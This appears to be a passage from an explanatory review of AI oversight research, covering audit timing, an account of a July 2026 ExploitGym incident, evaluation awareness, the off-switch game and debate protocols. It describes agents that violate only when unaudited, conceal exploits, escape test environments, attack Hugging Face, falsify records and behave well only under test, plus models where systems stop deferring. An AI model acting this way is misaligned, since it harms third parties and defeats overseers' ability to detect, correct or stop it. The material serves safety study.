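Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation, and the sanction if it is caught is 1,000. The provider audits 2 per cent of cases, but the agent can give up 2 points to learn whether an audit is coming. It then violates only in the other 98 per cent of cases and earns 0.98 × 10 − 2 = 7.8 points on average. To remove this gain, the provider has to audit at least 80 per cent of cases, a minimum that Gans and Holden call a floor. A larger sanction doesn't lower the floor, because the agent never incurs the sanction. Agents therefore have the most to gain from advance knowledge when audits are rare and sanctions are severe.

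A provider can also choose the scoring method at random. Suppose an exploit scores 10 under one grader and 2 under another, while authorised work scores 5 under both. If the two graders are equally likely, an agent trained to maximise its average score will choose the exploit, which averages 6. Training that puts enough weight on bad outcomes would make the agent prefer the certain 5 from authorised work. But this fails if the agent can conceal the exploit, losing half a point under either grader but raising the stricter grader's score from 2 to 6. The exploit then nets at least 5.5 under either grader, so the agent would choose it however cautious it is.

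Leaks also bias the overseer's statistics. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) studies a proposal to estimate how often an agent breaks the rules by auditing a random sample of its actions and scaling up the result. In a simulation of 500 episodes, the agent was told in advance which 20 per cent would be audited. It attempted violations in 79.2 per cent of all episodes but never in an audited one, so the estimated rate was 0 per cent, with an upper limit of about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

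Auditing more cases does not fix such an estimate. The error shrinks because fewer cases go unaudited, but the stated margin of error shrinks too, and it can exclude the true rate sooner. Zhu and colleagues recommend auditing after the agent has acted, when possible. If each draw covers one action, the agent then has nothing to detect before it acts. Agarwal and colleagues propose the same order for training a solver and an auditor. But an audit afterward cannot stop an irreversible action, so some checks have to come first.

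The simulation shows the worst case. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini with and without a visible audit notice, and its violation rate was only 7.5 percentage points higher without the notice. Even this difference depended on planted text telling the model to watch for the notice. They did not establish that a real model would exploit such a leak on its own.

### The July 2026 case

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a specified software weakness to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. Agents escaped their isolated test environments and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised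 message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents could already produce the correct flags. They kept going because the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so they could have scored full marks by submitting the flags. METR used AI to classify the motives that 100 agents expressed in their reasoning as they joined the attack. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to inspect these classifications in detail.

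Many agents were also working on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which also earned nothing. If trying to cheat had no other downside, an agent that cared only about its score could expect to do better by cheating than by stopping, unless it was certain to be caught. Agents that thought they had already lost their chance had even less reason to hold back. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

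Gans and Holden conclude that the sanction was too small and that OpenAI had set the grader in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it. They find that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts investigators saw to alter it. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries, but those it found were small tests. It found no case of an agent rewriting earlier entries, though it could not rule this out. The evidence might not have stayed safe for long, because OpenAI says that by 19 July, after the period METR studied, agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

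The model does not explain everything the agents did. METR found that some risked ruining their own task to get information for the others. A penalty on one agent's score gives little protection if the agent is willing to sacrifice that score for the group. The case also does not show that training taught the agents to conceal their conduct. Hochberg points out that they discussed tampering openly in their reasoning, and METR found that they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from humans.

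### Credit for stopping

Rewarding an agent for stopping can work even when it can erase all evidence. In the earlier example, erasing the evidence reduced the agent's gain from a violation by 4, to 6, whatever the audit rate. A reward of 7 for stopping therefore makes stopping the better choice. Violating without erasing the evidence still gains the agent 3 more than stopping, before any sanction, so auditing just over 3 per cent of cases with a sanction of 100 deters that as well. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

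However, an agent may collect the reward by giving up on tasks it could have solved. Hochberg analyses this with an agent that is unsure whether a task is possible. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and takes effort worth 0.3, while concealed cheating earns 0.6 on average after penalties. If the agent thinks the task has probability *w* of being impossible, honest work earns 0.7 × (1 − *w*) on average. Concealed cheating earns more once *w* exceeds about 14 per cent. A penalty alone can therefore get the agent to work honestly on tasks it is confident are possible, while it still cheats and conceals it on the rest.

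Now suppose the developer gives the agent a reward of 0.65 for reporting that a task is impossible. Reporting then always earns the agent more than concealed cheating, but it also earns more than honest work once *w* exceeds about 7 per cent, so the agent would give up on some tasks it would otherwise have attempted honestly. If the developer checks about 9 per cent of reports at random and gives no reward for those it finds to be false, the agent again works honestly until *w* reaches 14 per cent, and reports above that.

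This calculation assumes that the checks are always right, but as METR notes of ExploitGym, it can be hard to determine whether a task is possible. A developer might instead remove the reward for cheating, for example by repairing the flaw that makes it possible. Concealment then has no benefit in Hochberg's model, even if the monitor would have missed it. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, so such repairs may still favour forms of cheating that their monitors cannot see.

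A fine heavy enough to deter a first violation may give an agent that has already broken the rules no reason to admit it, while a fine light enough to encourage disclosure may fail to deter. Gans and Holden suggest a further sanction for continuing after a violation. This works if the agent cannot easily continue without leaving evidence and the provider can make the sanction large enough.

### Tests that reveal themselves

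A safety test before release raises a similar problem, because the system may be able to tell that it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers a worst-case system that uses every available cue, such as the wording of a task or the tools on offer. It behaves well when it thinks a test is likely and follows a different policy otherwise. Weak cues can add up over a long interaction. Running more tests does not help if they contain the same cues, since the system behaves well in all of them.

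Hiding which tasks are tests can both expose a misaligned system and improve its behavior, according to *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*. As a simplified example, suppose a developer tests a system once and gives it one real task if it passes. The system gains only by misbehaving on the real task, but it cannot tell the two apart or remember whether it has already been tested. If it misbehaves with probability *p* each time, it passes the test and then misbehaves on the real task with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest when *p* is one-half. The test then catches it half the time, and it misbehaves on the real task in only a quarter of all cases.

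With nine tests, the AI's best choice of *p* falls to 10 per cent. The tests catch it about 61 per cent of the time, and the chance that it misbehaves on the real task falls to about 4 per cent. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass all nine and misbehave on the real task every time.

Real tests probably leak some information. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much difference this can make:

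difference in expected harm ≤ *B* × √(2*I*)

Here *B* is the greatest harm a single action can do, and *I* is the information, measured in nats, that the interaction carries about whether it is a test. If tests and real use are equally likely, a cue that fully reveals which one it is carries about 0.69 nats. If *B* is 100 and *I* is 0.02, expected harm in tests and in real use can differ by at most 20. Reducing *I* to 0.005 halves that limit to 10. When *I* is above 0.5, the limit exceeds *B*, so the formula rules out nothing.

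The formula assumes that the same action does the same harm in both settings, and the factor of 2 applies when tests and real use are equally common. A related formula from Zhu and colleagues implies a factor of about 50 if only 1 per cent of interactions are tests, so it would set no limit on the difference even if only 0.02 nats leaked. Developers also cannot usually calculate *I* for a long interaction with a language model. A system with a small difference could still be unsafe, because it could behave equally badly in both settings.

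Santos-Grueiro also tried to reduce the leak through training. A small classifier, called a probe, predicted from a model's internal state which of two settings the model was in, while the model was trained to do its task and make the probe fail. The experiments used open models with seven or eight billion parameters and three artificial failures: agreeing with a user who believes the Earth is flat, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a memorised secret in a "debug mode". The training could suppress all three without a measurable loss in usefulness.

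The probe did not reliably show whether the training had worked. In one flat-Earth experiment, its accuracy fell to chance at about half the training pressure needed to stop the false agreement. In the insecure-code experiments, the bad behaviour could stop while the probe still detected the setting. Even when the probe fails, the model may still encode the information in a form that only a stronger probe could read. The method also needs examples labelled by setting, and Santos-Grueiro chose the cues in these experiments. A developer preparing a model for release may not know which cues distinguish its tests from real use.

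## When does an AI gain by deferring to a human?

The models so far concern systems that may gain from misconduct. Other models assume a system that tries to serve a person but does not fully know what that person wants. Such a system can do better by letting the person decide, because the decision carries information about what they want. This advantage can disappear as the system gets better at judging for itself.

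### The off-switch game

A system with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective changes this. In its model, a system is considering an action with value *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the system has only a probabilistic estimate of it. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the human approve it or press the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff.

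| System's move | If the human would approve | If the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Defer | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

As an example, suppose an assistant has drafted a reply to a supplier. Sending it is worth +10 to the user with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. Acting at once pays 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, and switching off pays 0. If the assistant defers, the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the reply is good or bad. Deferring therefore pays

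10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

Acting is better than switching off when *p* is above one-half, and worse when *p* is below one-half. Deferring is better than both only if *e* is below both *p* and 1 − *p*.

| Chance the action is good | Act | Defer, user never errs | Defer, user errs 5% of the time | Defer, user errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
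| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

If the assistant always acted, it would be wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Deferring to a human helps it only if the human is wrong less often than that. A system that is more reliable than its overseer, and sure of it, therefore stops deferring.

The assistant's choice depends on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates *p* at 99 per cent when the true value is 60 per cent, and the user errs 5 per cent of the time. It will act every time and earn 2 on average, whereas deferring would earn 5.5.

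Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Deferring is still better when the system is 99 per cent confident that the action is good, but only by 0.1. If reading each proposal took time worth 0.5 to the user, acting without asking would be better whenever *p* exceeded 95 per cent.

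### How human error changes the result

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a human who approves an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* = 5, the human errs about 12 per cent of the time on an action worth ±10, but under 2 per cent on one worth ±20. A system that is 90 per cent confident in its judgement would therefore act alone on the smaller decision and defer on the larger one.

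If the system's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

*σ*² × (the human's sensitivity to *U*) − |*μ*| × (the chance that the human overrules the system).

Sensitivity is the average increase in the chance of approval for each extra unit of value. The system has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

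Sometimes a system should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. The same reasoning applies to an adult overseer if the capability gap is wide enough, but then the only safeguard is the system's confidence in its own judgment.

A system that knows too little about its user's wishes cannot pick useful actions to propose, so a developer cannot solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the system had more actions to choose from. They also note that the user's decision is the system's only source of information in their model. If the system had another source of information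 about the user's wishes, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### Errors in the system's own beliefs

Uncertainty helps only if the system considers the right possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error removes the incentive to obey. A system must choose between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the −50 as +54.

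The faulty system is uncertain about the human's preferences, as the off-switch game recommends. But it rates the risky option higher in both cases, so nothing it learns from the human can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The loss of 50 occurs in 5 per cent of cases, so the average payoff would be −0.6 even if every other case earned the maximum of 2.

One remedy is to force the system to obey shutdown instructions. The human can then ask for the safe option and shut down any system that takes the risky path. This strategy yields 0.9 on average. However, the faulty system will avoid the shutdown button if it can reach its goal by a route where the button does not work. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. If the reward is large, working systems shut down too and produce nothing. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise have received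 works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's total reward, but fails if avoiding it increases that total even slightly.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, separate module whose code engineers can verify. The module would override the rest of the system even if the rest contains serious errors, and the system should have a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey considers such a design feasible but does not provide one.

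*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes another approach, which does not require uncertainty about preferences. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The proposal ranks the agent's values in strict order, so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh a value higher on the list. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for utilities that allow this kind of ranking, but combines them with uncertainty. Carey's concern still applies to such designs, because a programming error could affect the value at the top of the list.

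### When each side knows something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the system knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that even a system with the same goals as a perfectly rational human may do best by sometimes acting without permission.

In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays as follows:

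| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, a user with version 1.0 expects to lose 1 by approving, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 expects to gain 2 and approves. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and defers only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then 1 for legacy code and 2.5 for modern code, because users with version 1.0 refuse modern code, and the overall average rises to 1.75.

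Garber and colleagues prove that if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. They also show that giving the human more information can lead the system to defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always defers when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the pair can now avoid the worst combination and run the code in every other case.

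Allowing the assistant to send messages can also reduce deference. In one construction, adding one more message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans. But sharing everything may be impractical if the assistant has read a million lines of code.

Garber and colleagues argue that these departures from deference can be undesirable even though they maximise the human's payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They also find that giving the human more information can lower the shared payoff if the human overlooks what a request for approval implies. The system may then gain by keeping the human less informed.

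### Other ways of deciding

The case for deference resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that maximises expected payoff and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that AI systems may not meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because it might be misleading. An agent that is unsure whether it will update correctly may do the same, and exact updating is too hard to compute in many large problems.

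A developer could avoid building agents that decide in these ways. Neth replies that many people are risk-averse and may want their AI systems to be risk-averse too.

Even an agent that meets Good's conditions may not defer. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel and thinks the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer is wrong with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so the assistant books without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

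In the earlier example with payoffs of ±10, an assistant with the same 90 per cent confidence would tolerate an error rate of up to 10 per cent. The hotel threshold is much lower because mistaken refusals lose 45 on average, while mistaken approvals lose only 5. Misleading answers could come from a poor phone line, a lie or self-deception. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds the case of a person who cannot rank two outcomes, perhaps because their aims conflict. Such a person may refuse an action even if it would not make things worse.

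Good's theorem still holds in the hotel example. The assistant would never lose by hearing the answer if it could then ignore it, but deferring requires it to obey.

Neth accepts that a system should not obey an unreliable answer if its initial beliefs are sound. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make a system safe even if developers could not specify its objective correctly, and specifying its initial beliefs correctly may be just as hard. To the objection that failures to defer might be rare, Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible. A proof that a system will always defer may therefore need assumptions too strong to describe real systems.

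### The Oversight Game

In the off-switch game, deference comes from the system's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game*, by Overman and Bayati, instead derives it from the payoffs a designer gives both players. The paper adds a control layer to a trained agent whose behaviour stays fixed. At each step, the layer decides whether to let the agent's proposed action proceed ("play") or to ask the human, who simultaneously decides whether to trust or oversee.

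| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | proposed action goes ahead | proposed action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | proposed action goes ahead | human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human cannot stop an action if the AI plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask. The game therefore does not cover a system that avoids oversight. The audit models in the previous two sections are more relevant to that case.

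Their main guarantee relies on a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly what a player gains or loses whenever that player alone changes strategy. If a game has a potential function Φ, each player's total payoff *V* splits into two parts:

*V*(AI) = Φ + a remainder that depends only on the human's strategy

*V*(human) = Φ + a remainder that depends only on the AI's strategy

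The theorem also requires Overman and Bayati's ask-burden assumption, that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. This rules out cases where the human benefits from the questions themselves, apart from their effect on Φ.

Now suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one situation, and its payoff does not fall. The human's strategy has not changed, so neither has the AI's remainder. The change in the AI's payoff therefore equals the change in Φ, so Φ has not fallen. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the human's remainder. Neither change is negative, so the human is no worse off.

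For example, if the AI gains 3 by playing, Φ rises by 3. If the human's remainder rises by 1 because the human has one fewer question to answer, the human gains 4. Without the ask-burden assumption, the remainder could fall by 5, in which case the human would lose 2.

The same argument applies at each step of a sequence, so if the AI replaces asking with playing in one situation after another and its payoff never falls, the human's payoff never falls either.

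The theorem compares playing with asking, given what the human currently does. If the human approves everything, asking would not stop a harmful action, so it would leave the human no better off. The AI can therefore play the harmful action without violating the theorem.

### What the guarantee requires

The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. The theorem is then obvious, since anything that raises the AI's payoff raises the human's by the same amount. The hard part is ensuring that the reward represents what the human values and that the AI's behaviour follows it.

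Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which overseeing always shuts the system down, answering a question lowers the human's reward, and the human values the consequences of the proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. The last condition fails when an action benefits the AI and harms the human, which is when a guarantee would be most useful.

If the rewards differ only slightly, a weaker guarantee holds. Suppose each player's reward at each step is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most *κ* in either direction. A discount factor *γ* gives each step *γ* times the weight of the one before, so the private amounts add up to at most *κ*/(1 − *γ*) over time. Comparing asking with playing involves two totals for each player, or four in all. If switching to playing does not lower the AI's payoff, it can therefore lower the human's by at most

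4*κ*/(1 − *γ*).

This limit is 4 when *κ* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.9, and it rises to 40 when *γ* is raised to 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future. Small differences in reward can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably for systems that carry out long tasks.

In their experiments, Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalises unsafe actions and subtracts a small amount for asking and for overseeing. They prove that if some pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, the pair that does so with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce oversight by changing strategy alone without allowing an unsafe action. If each correction reduces performance on the original task by at most *ε*, the total loss is at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*).

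This does not make every equilibrium safe. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe action with a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If overseeing prevents the action, the shared payoffs are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to play and the human to trust. In the second equilibrium, neither player can prevent the harm alone, so a player who starts asking or overseeing alone only lowers their own payoff. The players can still learn to leave this equilibrium if both experiment. With these payoffs, the AI gains by asking once the human oversees more than one in 500 cases.

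### Two experiments with shared rewards

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a grid of 10 by 12 squares. They trained an agent to reach a goal efficiently, then placed lava in three spots along its usual routes. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, so each intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. The payoffs included penalties of 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for asking and overseeing.

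The control layer and the human each learned independently, using the shared reward. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached the goal. Both players began by intervening about half the time and ended at 28.2 per cent. An overseer who knows less about the task than the agent can therefore prevent harm, provided they can recognise danger and have a safe action available.

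The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email, payments and smart locks. In one, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a home but doesn't say for how long. One copy of a language model with about 30 billion parameters chose whether to play or ask, and a second copy took the human's role. Overman and Bayati trained the two copies on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

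| Average over 10 training runs | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated human oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Without communicating directly, the models learned when to ask and when to oversee. But the experiment did not test whether oversight works, because the rules made a risky step safe whenever the AI asked and the human oversaw. A real person might approve the wrong guest list or grow tired of questions. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work. The designers also labelled the risky steps and set the penalties in advance, which would be harder for an unfamiliar task.

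### When asking is a warning

The Oversight Game assumes that both players know how good the proposed action is. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) studies a version in which the human privately knows how much each outcome matters, while the AI privately knows how dangerous its proposal is. As in the Oversight Game, the players share a reward, and the human cannot override an action if the AI plays.

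In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the move will probably topple the stack. The operator cannot see this and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard. The move is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. Her expected payoff from letting it go ahead is therefore

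0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

She would intervene only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34 per cent, so if she treats a question from the robot as routine, she will approve the move. The robot expects this, and interrupting her carries a penalty of 100, so it does not ask and the stack probably falls.

The result changes if both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then infers from the question that the move is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot does not know whether this operator would object to the hazard, because another operator might put speed first. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she would object exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent. This threshold does not depend on how common hazards are.

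Tong attributes the avoidable harm to the lack of a credible signal and suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative. If the robot asked before every move, the operator would learn nothing from a question, so she would return to her estimate of +49 and approve. A system that asks too often can lose the benefit of asking, even if answering its questions takes little effort.

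Repeated experience can also correct the operator's beliefs. If the robot keeps making the hazardous move, she will soon see a toppled stack or a dropped item, which never happens with a sound shelf in this example. But she then learns through accidents, with an average loss of 840 each. The robot can instead ask whenever it detects a hazard, even though she will ignore the first question. If she later recognises what the question meant, she can stop the move from the next round onward. Because this benefit arrives a round late, the chance that she would object must be slightly higher for asking to be worthwhile, about 13 per cent if each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Tong shows that asking at every detected hazard beats never asking above this threshold, but does not determine the best strategy over many rounds.

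## Can AIs arguing against each other lead a weaker judge to the truth?

An overseer who cannot tell good proposals from bad ones gains little from being asked to approve an AI system's proposals. A second AI system may be able to point out the flaws. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on such debates.

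Debate is a zero-sum game whose designers try to choose rules under which equilibrium play produces the correct answer. The approach depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues leave to experiment. If this holds, a debater facing a capable opponent does best to give an answer it can defend truthfully. The debaters must also compete rather than collude against the judge.

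### Settling a large question by checking one step

Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are actually 168. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if her two numbers add up to 169, at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names a half she got wrong, and Alice has to split that half again. After about ten rounds, her false claim is about a single number, such as that 989 is prime. The judge finds that 989 is 23 × 43 and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob could not have named a half she got wrong.

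Doubling the range adds only one round. The judge does some addition and checks one number, even if the range is far too large for any computer to search. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can let a judge settle every problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly an enormous amount of time. By contrast, a judge who sees one AI's answer and its supporting evidence can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. The judge also need not read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of bits a judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

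The proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong, however long that would take to work out. Real AI systems can't always do this, and a dishonest debater can exploit that.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

In 2020, the AI researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits an easy question into subclaims that are too hard to check. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that Alice is wrong. Alice then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

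One of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and no one knows an efficient way to do that for a large enough number. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right range. Alice then splits the range he picked into ten more. After six rounds, Bob's chance of having followed the error is one in a million, so Alice almost always wins with an argument that both debaters know is wrong. The problem also arose in Barnes's experiments, where no one had designed a debate to produce it.

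Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step of the argument. Bob can stop her at any step he disputes, and the judge then checks that step. Bob only has to repeat individual steps, so an honest debater needs a feasible amount of computing even if a dishonest opponent has vastly more.

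The protocol also covers steps whose outcome varies, such as a question that people sometimes answer differently. Alice states the probability of each outcome, and the judge tests a disputed probability by sampling. The number of samples depends on how sensitive the result is to small errors, not on the length of the argument. This number can still be impractically large, and the formula in one version of the protocol requires millions of samples.

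Alice also has to do much more work. For a complex software change, she would need to document every piece of code well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the 2018 protocol, the debaters could explain only the disputed part.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep that advantage without letting Alice hide an error. The protocol dates from 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into parts, while Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

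1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw from Bob's probabilities gives an answer for each subclaim, and these imply an answer to the larger claim. Alice gains if she has correctly said whether Bob's earlier probability for that claim was too high or too low.
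5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats. At the lowest level, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Alice now has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob had to find her false subclaim. In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice cannot locate the false one either, so she will probably choose a true claim, on which Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way again, he is off by about 1 point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gains little by hiding the flaw.

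The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, a property called completeness. Suppose her claim is true but Bob gives it only a 60 per cent chance, an error of 40 points. To stay consistent, he must also underrate some of her subclaims. How far he must underrate them depends on the argument's stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure with a number *ρ*. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. With *ρ* = 4, Bob must be off by at least 10 points on some subclaim. His error can shrink by a factor of 4 at each level, so the protocol makes the reward for exposing it grow by the same factor, and an honest Alice eventually recovers more than she lost earlier.

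Soundness is the matching guarantee against a dishonest Alice. With *d* levels of subclaims, the two guarantees are approximately:

honest Alice's average payoff ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1)

any Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

The error *η* shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004, while an Alice who is right half the time earns at most about 0.002 plus *η*. The protocol can therefore distinguish them only if *η* is below about 0.002. The computing power Bob needs grows with 1/*η*² and with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. Since 2^(3*q*) is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, the method is practical only when each step has few subclaims.

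### What stability rules out

Suppose Alice concludes that most of 99 published papers support a medical treatment, and she says that 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If exactly 17 were wrong, and each of the 66 was equally likely to be one of them, the conclusion would be certain to fail, but each paper would have about a 26 per cent chance of being wrong. This makes *ρ* about 4. If only 50 papers supported the treatment, one error would overturn the majority and *ρ* would be 50, as it would for a proof with 50 steps that must all be correct.

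Bob can defeat a correct but unstable argument by slightly understating the probabilities of many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because people's judgments are imprecise, and a conclusion that depends on all of them being right is suspect. Alice needs only one stable way to split the problem, but some problems may have none that she can find and answer. An unstable argument can therefore cause the protocol to reject a true claim, but it does not help Alice win with a false one, because soundness does not require stability.

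The July 2026 correction concerned this condition. The original version defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong and allows errors to occur together in any pattern, as might happen if 17 papers all relied on one flawed dataset. An argument is stable only if it can withstand such shared errors to the degree that *ρ* specifies.

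Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. He constructs his probabilities by repeatedly playing against her strategy and adjusting them wherever she could distinguish them from the truth. This works only if her strategy stays fixed, so the theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. If Alice can answer her subclaims and her arguments are stable on nearly all questions, she is correct on nearly all questions in every such equilibrium. This is an invariant across equilibria, but it does not cover training, when Alice's strategy changes and Bob may have no good reply to her current strategy because he was trained against an earlier one.

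### Objecting to a fragile argument

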